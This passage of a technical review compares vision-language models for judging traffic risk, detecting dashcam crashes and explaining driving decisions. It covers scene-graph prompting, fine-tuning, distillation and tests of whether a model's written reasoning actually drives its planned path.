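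CLAIR nearly doubled as well, so the captions probably improved in meaning and not just in style. But a correct suggestion doesn't guarantee a useful caption. In one scene, a truck ahead was slowing to yield to oncoming traffic. The tuned model correctly suggested slowing down, but its caption gave no reason to do so, describing only a truck driving at a normal city speed near the centre of the road.

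### Which cues matter

The team also removed cues from the prompted pipeline, one at a time and then all together. They scored only the captions, using CLAIR and METEOR, the latter a measure of word overlap that also counts synonyms as matches.

| Cues in the prompt | METEOR | CLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 21.2 |
| Lanes and depth | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Motion and depth | 23.9 | 21.8 |
| Motion and lanes | 26.4 | 23.1 |
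| All three | 33.9 | 30.5 |

All three cues together helped much more than any two. This makes sense, because a car's distance means little without its lane and movement. The most important cue depended on the measure. Removing motion lowered the METEOR score the most (by 11.2 points), while removing lanes lowered the CLAIR score the most (by 8.7 points).

The smaller differences may be noise. The version without cues has a METEOR score identical to that of Qwen2.5-VL in the main comparison, so the captions are probably the same, yet their CLAIR scores differ by about 3 points (21.2 and 24.3). Adding a pair of cues never raised the score by much more than that. The test also doesn't show whether the cues improve the safety suggestions, which are what a driver would notice.

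### Does a scene graph improve the risk decision?

DRAMA-X uses frames from the same dataset to compare answering in one pass with describing the scene first. In the second method, a VLM writes a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and how they relate to each other ("next to", "on"). It then adds each object's direction of movement. GPT-4o reads the result, decides whether the scene is risky and suggests an action. None of the models was trained for the task.

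For four of the five models, F1 on the risk question rose sharply. Qwen2.5-VL went from 66.7% to 95.4% and GPT-4o from 28.5% to 91.6%. But nearly all the scenes are labelled risky, so always answering "yes" would score even higher. From the published F1, balanced accuracy and share of risky scenes, one can work out roughly what each system did:

| Model | Risky scenes flagged, direct → graph | Safe scenes cleared, direct → graph | Balanced accuracy, direct → graph |
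|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 54% → 91% | 50% → 13% | 52.1% → 51.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 51% → 48% | 41% → 62% | 46.1% → 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 97% → 18% | 57.0% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% → 92% | 47% → 13% | 49.4% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51% → 94% | 50% → 4% | 50.5% → 48.8% |

Four of the systems started answering "yes" most of the time. They caught more risky scenes but also raised more false alarms, so their balanced accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from random guessing. LLaVA-v1.6 was the exception and gained 9 points, although its F1 fell slightly. The full dataset has only about 170 safe scenes, so differences of 2 or 3 points in balanced accuracy mean little.

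Godbole and colleagues prefer Qwen2.5-VL's result with the graph, despite its lower balanced accuracy, because the system's main purpose is to find hazards. But with the graph, the model also raises an alarm in 96% of safe scenes, so its alarms would be of little use to a driver.

GPT-4o makes the final decision in every graph-based system, whichever model wrote the graph, so for the other models the comparison also changes which model decides. GPT-4o's own results don't have this problem, and they show that adding the graph made it flag far more scenes without making it better at telling them apart.

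The accuracy of the graph seems to have mattered little. Molmo-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini each located at most about 2% of the people, yet their F1 scores with the graph were all above 91%. Even with correct information at every stage, the Qwen2.5-VL system reached a balanced accuracy of only 54.6%. One reason may be that DRAMA's risk label reflects whether the driver had cause to brake, which may depend on a traffic light or a car rather than on the pedestrians in the graph.

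The graph did help with more specific questions. Qwen2.5-VL located 48.5% of pedestrians and cyclists with the graph and 38.0% without it, and identified their direction of movement in 17.2% of cases with it and 13.5% without. When the prompt included the correct boxes, the model identified direction in 41.7% of cases, so finding the people was a large part of the problem.

### Adding the images back

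A text record can omit something obvious in the image, so a system could give the model both. In the dual-stage study by Carvalho and colleagues, GPT-4o received the image and the record, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat received only the record.

GPT-4o gave higher risk levels on average and rated more scenes as high-risk. It also cited fewer pieces of evidence, wrote shorter answers and expressed less uncertainty. All three models most often named pedestrians as the main risk. Otherwise, DeepSeek-Chat tended to mention rear-end collisions, GPT-4o-mini conflicts with vehicles to the side, and GPT-4o dense traffic.

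The images may explain these differences. Traffic density, for instance, is easier to judge from a picture than from a list of detections. But GPT-4o is also a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, and Carvalho and colleagues didn't run it without the images. There is no answer key, so GPT-4o's higher ratings could reflect either better judgement or excessive caution. Its shorter list of evidence also makes its answers harder to check against the record.

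### Should the text contain facts or rules?

A description can go beyond positions and speeds and state what they imply. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a logic program of 177 hand-written rules, 39 of which identify specific risks. The program checks every rule against the detected objects and passes on only the conclusions whose conditions all hold.

In one scene, a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly for no visible reason. The program infers that something hidden may be crossing in front of that vehicle, and the VLM chooses to brake hard. A system that searches for rules by keyword finds some about pedestrians, including one about a person lying in the road, and chooses to slow down gently. A view from above shows that a pedestrian was crossing out of sight.

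The team measured the effect on route planning, not on risk grades. Their planner uses a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, and the planning score combines safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving. They tested it on 387 held-out scenes and changed only the risk information in the prompt.

| Risk information in the prompt | Planning score | Collision score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55 | 86.22 |
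| Rules found by keyword (best version) | 62.88 | 87.53 |
| Text of the rules that apply | 62.68 | 89.11 |
| Inferred facts about the scene | 63.22 | 89.24 |
| Inferred facts and rule text | 64.18 | 90.29 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that facts about the scene add something beyond the rule text. The two planning scores, 63.22 and 62.68, are too close to establish this. The difference in the collision score is about half a scene out of 387. The rule text also came from rules the program had already found to apply, so it gave the model indirect information about the scene.

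The gain from using both is more convincing. The collision score rose by about 4 points, or roughly 16 scenes, compared with no risk information. The planned routes didn't become more like those of human drivers, so the benefit was mainly in avoiding collisions. Part of the gain could come from the model having seen both kinds of text during training, but the paper doesn't specify the training prompts.

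As in any system that describes the scene before judging risk, errors in the description can affect the program's result. A missed or misplaced object can stop a rule from applying or trigger the wrong one. The risk rules also cover only 27 types of hazard.

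## How much does training improve the detection of crashes and near-crashes?

Without fine-tuning, many models classify almost every dashcam clip as "normal driving" when prompted to detect crashes. Training on labelled crashes largely corrects this, and the largest reported gains come from VLM-AutoDrive, an NVIDIA project by Bhat and colleagues.

### VLM-AutoDrive

The team started with about 10,000 40-second Nexar videos, of which about 1,000 contain a collision and 9,000 a near-collision. They cut the videos into about 53,000 overlapping clips of four to six seconds. Usually only one clip per video contains the event, and the others are labeled normal driving. The normal clips come from the same cameras and roads as the events, so a model can't use the camera or road to guess the label.

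The training data combined multiple-choice questions, captions, open questions and worked reasoning. The stated total of about 349,000 annotations is somewhat inflated because it counts both the 53,000 original multiple-choice questions and a rebalanced set of 68,000 made from them. Some captions came from details that people had recorded about each event, such as the side of impact and who was to blame. Language models wrote most of the other text.

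Bhat and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, making one pass through the data on 32 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They don't mention LoRA, and this much hardware suggests that they updated most or all of the weights. The table gives the results on the 198 test clips, with the published recalls converted into numbers of clips.

| Model | Version | Collisions found (of 66) | Near-collisions found (of 66) | Normal clips recognised (of 66) | Accuracy |
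|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 7B | untrained | 0 | 5 | 65 | 35.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason1 7B | tuned | 36 | 55 | 62 | 77.3% |
| NVILA-8B | untrained | 0 | 33 | 44 | 38.9% |
| NVILA-8B | tuned | 46 | 61 | 64 | 86.4% |

Both tuned models still missed many collisions. The published precisions and recalls imply that Cosmos classified at least 20 of its 30 missed collisions as near-collisions, and NVILA at least 15 of its 20. The remaining difficulty is mostly in telling whether the vehicles touched, which matters to an insurer but much less to someone searching hours of footage for dangerous moments.

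The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ clips is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The tuned Cosmos model's collision recall of 55% on 66 clips has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so NVILA's lead on collisions could be partly luck. The margin for accuracy on all 198 clips is 5 to 6 points, far smaller than the gains of 42 and 47 points from training.

The false alarm rate is much less certain, and it matters more in real use. NVILA raised an alarm on 2 of the 66 normal clips. With so few clips, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At the observed rate, if one clip in 10,000 contained an event, there would be about 300 false alarms for every real event.

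Other untrained models also tend to miss accidents. *AITP* (2026) tests whether models can assign responsibility for an accident. Four general-purpose models were right on 6% to 34% of the accident videos and on at least 97% of the videos without an accident. A model trained partly with LoRA recognised far more accidents (72% right) but made more mistakes on ordinary traffic (81% right).

### What drove the gain

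When Bhat and colleagues trained Cosmos on the clips in their original proportions, its accuracy rose to 56.6% but its collision F1 stayed at zero. Only about 2% of those clips show a collision. When the team then repeated each collision clip 15 times and each near-collision clip twice, collision F1 rose to 0.64 and accuracy to 76.3%.

The 11,000 collision examples in the balanced set are only about 730 different clips, repeated. The repetition increases the penalty for ignoring collisions. The model may also learn to expect a collision in about one clip in six, which would lead to too many alarms in ordinary driving.

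Frame rate had an even larger effect:

| Frames per second | Frames in six seconds | Collision F1 | Near-collision F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 40.9% |
| 15 | 90 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 65.7% |
| 30 | 180 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 76.3% |

If the critical part of a clip lasts 0.17 to 0.5 seconds, a model that receives one frame per second has only a 17% to 50% chance of getting any frame from it. Detection of near-collisions probably suffered most because the road soon looks normal again, whereas frames from after a collision may show stopped or damaged cars.

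Bhat and colleagues also credit the variety of their training data, but the evidence for this is weak for Cosmos. It gave 151 correct answers out of 198 after training on the balanced multiple-choice questions alone, and 153 after training on the full mixture. NVILA benefited more. Its accuracy rose from 80.3% with multiple-choice questions alone to 83.8% with captions added and 86.4% with open questions added too, or 12 more clips correct in total. The 33-billion-parameter NVILA did slightly worse than the 8-billion version (80.3% against 83.8%), which the team attributes to the limited amount of data.

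All these comparisons seem to use the same 198 test clips, so the final scores may be a little too high. The untrained models received only a plain question with three options, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better prompt could have raised their scores.

A model may not need a high frame rate for the whole clip. In *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline*, Saha, Mannan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B without fine-tuning, in two passes. The first pass samples the whole clip sparsely to estimate when the collision happens. The second examines a short window around that moment, with each tracked vehicle marked in the image and its coordinates given as text. On 2,027 clips from real surveillance cameras, the system scored 0.504 on a measure that combines the time, place and type of the collision, compared with 0.412 for the best baseline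 from the benchmark's organisers. The task is to describe a collision, not to decide whether one occurred, but a second pass like this might also help models detect crashes without fine-tuning.

### A lower score when the model reasons first

Cosmos-Reason1 is designed to reason before it answers, but after training on multiple-choice questions, captions and open questions, it stopped doing so even when prompted to. Bhat and colleagues restored this ability by adding worked reasoning to the training data. A version of DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, wrote the reasoning from captions of the clips, and they kept only the examples whose final answer matched the label.

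After training on 12,000 such examples, Cosmos was right 52.8% of the time when it reasoned first. Doubling the examples' weight in training raised this to 61.1%, and adding reasoning about other aspects of the scene raised it to 63.1%. But this last model was right 77.3% of the time when it answered directly, which is 28 more clips than when it reasoned first.

Bhat and colleagues suspect that their reasoning data had too few examples and too little variety. How they made the data may also have contributed, because the captions included details from the human records, such as the side of impact. The written reasoning could therefore include facts that are hard to see in the video, and a model trained on it may learn to generate such details confidently even when it can't detect them.

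### Crashes seen from the roadside

In *CrashSight*, Gan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a broader understanding of crashes. They made about 13,000 multiple-choice questions from 250 roadside-camera clips, each showing a collision or near miss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. Training took about four hours on one A100 GPU. No test clips appeared in the training set.

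| Question type | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tuned | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, weather and lighting | 67.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Who was involved | 51.9% | 63.2% | 94.7% |
| How the crash happened | 55.4% | 68.7% | 93.8% |
| Who was at fault | 66.7% | 83.9% | 94.5% |
| What happened afterwards | 74.2% | 84.3% | 95.1% |
| Order of events | 66.7% | 76.2% | 94.8% |
| Questions the video can't answer | 73.3% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
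| All questions | 62.9% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter version reached 74.7% overall, more than any model in the test that wasn't fine-tuned, including InternVL3-8B (68.7%). The 7B model improved most on questions that can't be answered from the video, such as whether a driver had been drinking. The correct answer to these questions is often "cannot be determined", and a model can learn to choose it without getting better at detecting crashes.

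Training helped much less with identifying the road users, where the tuned model still trailed the experts by more than 31 points. Gan and colleagues cite the frozen vision encoder and the small number of frames as reasons. Their paper gives the number of frames as four in one place and eight in another. The clips last up to about 70 seconds, so the impact can easily fall between two frames. Distant pedestrians and cyclists are also hard to make out at the study's low resolution.

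Training also introduced new errors. On the 1,962 test questions, it corrected 381 wrong answers but turned 117 correct ones wrong.

Gan and colleagues highlight that InternVL3-8B without fine-tuning beat both tuned models on questions about the order of events, with 85.7% accuracy. But judging by the error counts, there were only about 21 of these questions, so InternVL3-8B led the tuned 7B model by about two answers. A larger InternVL3 model also drafted the captions and wrote the questions, which may have favoured smaller models in the same family.

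### Hazard type and severity

*Safety4DM* covers floodwater, snow and obstacles on the road. It fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL with LoRA on 4,800 images and tested them on 1,200 others. The table shows how often each model identified the hazard and how often it got both the hazard and its severity right.

| Model | Hazard, untuned → tuned | Hazard and severity, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
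| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63.9% → 99.1% | 32.5% → 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 85.6% → 98.6% | 66.0% → 89.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.9% → 98.6% | 70.3% → 89.6% |

The tuned 2B model beat the untuned 8B model by 17 points on the combined score. Part of the 2B model's improvement from tuning was in formatting, because the scoring script couldn't read 233 (19%) of the untuned 2B model's answers.

Judging severity remained harder than recognition, especially for floodwater. The 8B model's combined score rose by 35 points for snow but only 8 for floodwater, to 78.0%. The floodwater levels depend on whether the deepest point is below 15 cm, between 15 and 30 cm, or deeper. An image shows only the water's surface, so the model has to infer the depth from cues such as how much of a tyre is under water. More training on similar images can't help much when an image contains nothing to judge the depth against.

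The near-perfect recognition scores may not carry over to other cameras. All three tuned models recognised every obstacle scene, while the untuned ones recognised 49% to 71%. But many of the obstacle images came from the Lost and Found dataset, while the images of normal roads came from BDD100K, so a tuned model could have learned partly to recognise which dataset an image came from.

Training on very little data may not help. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) reports no meaningful gain over near-random scores after fine-tuning three small VLMs on 200 images, though the study concerned danger near robots, not in traffic.

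### Predicting a collision with a smaller, faster model

A warning system has to recognise danger before the crash and respond in time. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Explainable Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used five-second clips that end one, two or three seconds before a collision. They fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2, which has 8.4 billion parameters, using LoRA, then used it as the teacher for Qwen2-VL-2B, a student model a quarter of its size.

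This technique is called knowledge distillation. The student learns the correct text and also learns to imitate the teacher's internal vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{MSE}(s_k W_k,\; t_k)$$

Here $s_k$ and $t_k$ are the student's and teacher's vectors at layer $k$, and MSE is their mean squared difference. The trained matrix $W_k$ converts the student's vectors to the size of the teacher's. Both models have $K = 28$ layers, and the team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two parts have equal weight.

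Averaged over the three time gaps, the student's accuracy was 58.9% without training, 75.1% with ordinary LoRA training and 82.4% with distillation. The teacher reached 84.7%. Before training, the same model reached 67.1% when asked a direct question.

| Clip ends before the collision | Teacher: accuracy | Teacher: time to answer | Student: accuracy | Student: time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
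| 1 second | 87.2% | 2.8 s | 84.3% | 1.2 s |
| 2 seconds | 85.3% | 2.9 s | 82.8% | 1.2 s |
| 3 seconds | 81.7% | 2.7 s | 80.2% | 1.2 s |

If the models start one second before the crash, when accuracy is highest, both would finish after it. If they start three seconds before, the student would leave the driver about 1.8 seconds to react and the teacher only 0.3. The student's extra speed is therefore well worth the small loss in accuracy, at least on the workstation that Zhang and colleagues used.

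The accuracy may be too high because the pre-crash clips and the normal clips came from different datasets, so a model could separate them partly by video quality or camera type. Zhang and colleagues converted the clips to the same length and frame rate and checked that both sources covered similar roads and weather, but other differences could remain. VLM-AutoDrive avoids this problem by taking its normal clips from the same videos as its crashes.

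A follow-up experiment could have settled whether the model only recognised which dataset a clip came from. The team relabelled clips as safe if only other vehicles crashed, so the crash dataset should contain both labels. Accuracy at one second rose from 87.2% to 91.7%, whereas a model that only recognised the dataset should have done worse. However, the new scores are consistent with a test set of 300 collision clips, the same number as before the relabelling, so it is unclear how many test clips changed label.

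One weakness of the explanations is that those for normal clips aren't based on the video. Llama 3 8B, a text-only model, wrote them from the label alone, as descriptions of safe driving. Zhang and colleagues checked 800 descriptions from both classes and found no serious contradictions, but a very general description could pass this check. A model trained on such text may learn to write plausible statements that the driving is safe instead of describing the scene.

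### Silence, observation or alert

VLAlert, a model by Wang and colleagues, selects one of three actions every second: stay silent, observe or alert the driver. "Observe" means there are signs of danger but not yet enough evidence for a warning.

Each second, a LoRA-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B receives eight frames and writes a short note on the safety-relevant evidence in each frame. Small additional networks use the model's internal vectors for these notes to estimate the danger and choose an action. The action then determines the spacing of the next eight frames, which are spread over a long period after "silent" and close together after "alert" to capture fast movement. The driver gets a warning only after two consecutive seconds of "alert". Each decision takes about 0.18 seconds on an RTX 5090.

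On held-out clips from the four datasets used in training, VLAlert raised an alert in 88.4% of the dangerous videos. But only 18.8% of the seconds it flagged fell within the five seconds before an event, when the labels call for a warning. This precision, together with its F1 and balanced accuracy, implies that it flagged about 70% of the seconds labeled for a warning and about 40% of the rest. The two-second rule should remove some of these false alarms, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many warnings a driver would get per hour.

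VLAlert was tested on new data consisting of 221 clips in which a driver took over from an assistance system. It raised an alert during the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of clips, and its first alert in that period came 3.9 seconds ahead on average. For Open-BADAS, a trained video model that doesn't use language, the figures were 74.2% and 3.5 seconds. These results are hard to interpret because every clip contains a takeover, so a system that is on alert much of the time would also do well.

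VLAlert also raised an alert in 88.9% of the simulated roadside crashes, an average of 7.3 seconds before the crash. Here its alerts clearly depended on the scene. It raised one in all 405 sideswipe crashes and 94% of rear-end crashes, but in only 70% of side-on crashes at junctions and 21% of single-vehicle crashes. In side-on crashes, the second vehicle often appears just before impact. Single-vehicle crashes have no other road user to watch, and the descriptions used in training contain little about a car losing control.

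The "observe" option helped only slightly. When the part of the model that chooses the action was retrained without this option, AUROC fell from 0.734 to 0.705 or 0.726, depending on whether the seconds labeled "observe" were counted as silent or alert, and F1 barely changed. The small effect may be partly because only 5% of the training seconds had this label, and 95% of those came from a single dataset, DoTA.

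### Does detection need a language model?

Fine-tuned VLMs clearly beat untuned ones, but video models without language often do almost as well. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Open-BADAS raised an alert in 88.2% of the dangerous videos, almost the same share as VLAlert, though its AUROC was lower (0.610 against 0.689). Training Open-BADAS's small output network took about 6 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for all of VLAlert. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a Swin Transformer, an image model without language, averaged 81.3%, 3.4 points below their tuned teacher.

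*FLaRA* (2026), another system of this kind, predicts how its internal representation of the scene will change. It has 84 million trained weights and an average precision of 86.6% on the Nexar challenge data. It also beat BADAS by 18.4 points on DAD without training on that dataset. Bhat and colleagues used different Nexar clips and a different task, so we can't tell from their results whether a tuned VLM would do better.

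A system can also separate detection from explanation. In *Beyond the Beep* (2026), a video model without language scores the risk and marks the part of the frame that influenced the score most. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B then describes the hazard in one sentence and suggests an action. Fine-tuning made its suggested actions match the reference 3.6 times as often. In this design, the language model can't raise or suppress an alarm, so training it improves the explanation without affecting detection.

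## Does step-by-step reasoning make risk judgements more accurate, or only easier to read?

Reasoning before answering lowered the accuracy of the tuned Cosmos model in VLM-AutoDrive, and prompts that asked for reasoning helped Gemini little in NuRisk. Reasoning is still useful because it gives an accident investigator statements to check, such as "the car ahead braked for no visible reason", which a risk grade alone does not.

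A good explanation has three properties, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **It is readable.** People can follow it and act on it. To test this, researchers need readers.
- **It is true of the scene.** The objects it names exist and behave as described. To test this, someone has to compare it with the images or with reliable labels.
- **It is faithful.** It reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, researchers have to change something, such as the reasoning itself or the object it names as the cause, and see whether the answer changes.

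Suppose a model grades a scene as dangerous because it is dark, but its explanation cites a cyclist who really is there. The explanation is readable and true, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't give the model's actual reason. Whether reasoning improves accuracy is a separate question. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves the result, and point out that it can be functional without being faithful.

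### PR-Reasoner: better advice, but little progress on the hazard

Liu and colleagues built a system called PR-Reasoner for their test of hidden hazards, described in the first section. It writes five steps: a description of the scene, the precursor, the hidden risk, a driving suggestion and a short command such as "slow down and keep lane".

The PotentialRiskQA dataset marks when the precursor appears, when the hazard becomes visible and when the collision or near-collision happens. The median time to the collision or near-collision is about 2.9 seconds from the precursor and 1.5 seconds from the visible hazard, so a driver who understands the precursor has roughly twice as long to react. Each of the 523 scenarios has a complete five-step answer and a separate question and answer for each step.

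In the 2026 version of the study, the team used rank-8 LoRA to train seven Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on two general driving datasets and then on PotentialRiskQA. They kept 15% of the scenarios, about 78, for testing. Qwen-VL-max scored the answers, and the team converted the scores to a 0-to-1 scale. The table shows results for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, with 95% intervals. Both versions received the same prompt and frames.

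| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | 0.349 ± 0.044 | 0.483 ± 0.050 |
| Risk cognition (the right hazard, for the right reason) | 0.359 ± 0.094 | 0.389 ± 0.098 |
| Avoiding unsupported risks | 0.043 ± 0.043 | 0.261 ± 0.098 |
| Quality of the suggested action | 0.595 ± 0.049 | 0.807 ± 0.029 |

The advice improved a lot, but the model hardly got better at identifying the hazard. The judge gave up to 3 points per scenario for risk cognition, so the scores correspond to about 84 and 91 points out of 234. The intervals overlap widely, but all seven models improved on this measure, by 0.09 on average. Training probably helps somewhat, although the seven results aren't independent because they come from the same scenarios.

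A model can give good advice without identifying the hazard, because slowing down is sensible in most of these scenes. Every scenario contains a hazard, so a model that always advised slowing down might score well. The study doesn't report such a baseline, and it has no ordinary scenes in which the same advice would be a false alarm.

Another experiment suggests that the model learned more than just to be cautious. The team fed the model's internal vectors to a small route planner. Training the model raised the planning score from 67.1 to 71.1, and the planned routes also made more progress. But the planner never used the written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that writing out the reasoning helped.

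### What the prompt did and what training did

Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler prompts on the untrained model. One had the model give the risk and then an action. The other, adapted from an earlier system called Think-Driver, had it describe the scene first. The precursor prompt also had it look for a warning sign.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Risk cognition | Avoiding unsupported risks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
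| Risk, then action | 0.338 | 0.184 | 0.577 |
| Scene, risk, action | 0.346 | 0.139 | 0.549 |
| Precursor prompt | 0.359 | 0.043 | 0.595 |
| Precursor prompt, trained | 0.389 | 0.261 | 0.807 |

With the precursor prompt, the untrained model made far more unsupported claims. A request to find something unusual may lead a model to report warning signs in ordinary traffic. Training more than reversed the increase, but the resulting score of 0.261 is still low.

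InternVL3.5-4B scored 0.098 on this measure with both the precursor prompt and the simplest prompt. With the scene-first prompt it scored 0.175, slightly above the trained version's 0.162, but its action score with that prompt was only 0.290, compared with 0.832 after training.

The separate questions about each step seem to have helped. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.098 for avoiding unsupported risks when the team trained it on complete answers only, and 0.261 when they included the separate questions. But these questions also gave the model six times as many examples from PotentialRiskQA, so some of the gain may come from more training. The team didn't train a version that gives only the command, so the results don't show whether the reasoning improves the advice.

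Small differences in risk cognition scores can also depend on the set-up. Giving the trained model one second of video instead of two raised its score from 0.389 to 0.444, a larger change than training produced.

The team inspected low-scoring answers from the trained Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 80.6% attached a position or action to the wrong object. For example, an answer might say that a van is braking when it is the car beside it. The figure covers only the poor answers they inspected, apparently including some from training scenarios, so it isn't the model's overall error rate. But these errors are serious in an explanation, because the text reads well and mentions real objects, so a reader would have to look at the scene to notice the mistake.

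The full chain added only about a third of a second compared with giving the command alone. It raised the response time from 2.02 to 2.35 seconds for Qwen3-VL-8B (16%) and from 1.15 to 1.49 seconds for InternVL3.5-4B (30%). The median gap between the precursor and the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds, so even without the reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B would usually answer after the hazard had come into view.

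### Training on reasoning or on answers alone

Chahe trained two versions of each of four models, one on answers alone and one on reasoning followed by the answer. The PR-Reasoner study lacks this comparison. The data were 5,280 questions about 800 moments of driving, each shown from six cameras. The questions covered perception, prediction and planning, so the test is broader than risk assessment. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and was given the correct answers beforehand.

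| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 32% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 32% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 26% | 68% |

The zeros almost certainly come from the answer format, since even guessing would get some yes-or-no questions right. Something probably also went wrong with the training or output format of three of the answer-only models. A model trained on short reference answers should pick up their wording, and LLaVA did, with a BLEU-4 of 0.55. The other three scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and some answers from the 7B Qwen model were a jumble of object codes.

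The LLaVA comparison may be the fairest of the four, although Chahe treats it as an exception. Training on reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy by 5 points but lowered its overall score, which also counts text similarity and a judge's ratings, from 0.54 to 0.51. So the experiment is good evidence that training on reasoning can work, but weak evidence that it is much better than properly training on answers.

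### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Drive-P2D* scores a model's answer and its reasoning separately. It has 6,650 questions about 1,295 images, covering the most important object, the conditions and the best driving decision. For each question, the model writes its reasoning and then chooses from fixed options.

The researchers sorted the faults in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B into nine types. Logical errors were the most common for both models. The next most common were overlooking cues, such as brake lights, and inventing objects. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning, so accuracy alone can make a model's reasoning look better than it is.

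Naming the right objects also barely predicted making the right decision, with correlations mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The link would probably be stronger if the models based their decisions on the objects they name.

A test with pairs of nearly identical images supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.6 7B chose the best action for 45% of the images, but never for both images in a pair. If its errors were independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. It probably gave the same answer twice when the small difference between the images called for two different actions. The 72B LLaVA model got both right in 21% of pairs, close to the 23% expected if its errors were independent.

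The written reasoning did help the researchers find a plausible cause for one problem. InternVL2.5-38B did worse than smaller models in its family, and its reasoning on one task relied on the assumption that it had to pick an option from every category. Rewording the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between answers and reasoning, using 7,285 questions about what causes a car's behaviour. A driving model called ORION answered 57.3% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing, but its reasoning scored only 0.19 out of 2.

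Driving training also lowered accuracy on these questions. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below the general-purpose model with the same backbone, and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below its counterpart. Formatting probably explains some of Alpamayo's loss, because its 36.9% accuracy is below chance and unreadable answers counted as wrong.

### What happens when researchers change the reasoning

ORION and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which output a path for the car as well as text. Most direct tests of faithfulness in driving use such models, so they measure changes in the planned path rather than in a risk grade. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that these tests are necessary because, in some models, the text and the path come from the same visual features, so they can agree even if the path doesn't depend on the text.

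Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four models while keeping the images the same. Any change of text can shift a model's path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. The table gives the remaining change in the path as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

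| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten to differ | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its content did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the text's meaning. AutoVLA is the most similar to a VLM that writes a risk grade, because it generates its path token by token after the reasoning. Its result shows that an answer generated after reasoning doesn't necessarily depend on that reasoning.

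These percentages need careful interpretation. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so 19% isn't necessarily small. A good model should also give little weight to a false sentence when it conflicts with the camera images.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar difference between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. At first ORION looked the more faithful, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going matched its path in 74% to 100% of cases. The team then took the text from a moment when ORION had braked and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road:

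- The original text shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 m on average.
- The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 m.
- The word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it in 90.4% of steps, by 0.85 m.

ORION evidently reacted to patterns in the text rather than to its meaning. With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, text about a car or pedestrian ahead shortened the path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. With the false text about a car, the vehicle travelled 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds than it did without it. Nguyen and colleagues regard this effect as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real footage and may rely less on its vision in a simulator.

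The effects were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1, the earlier version. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching its actions to its reasoning. But they also report that the newer version has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the cause isn't certain.

Chembu and colleagues got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path didn't change at all when they replaced its reasoning. They tested only one scene, though, and the right action may have been clear from the images alone.

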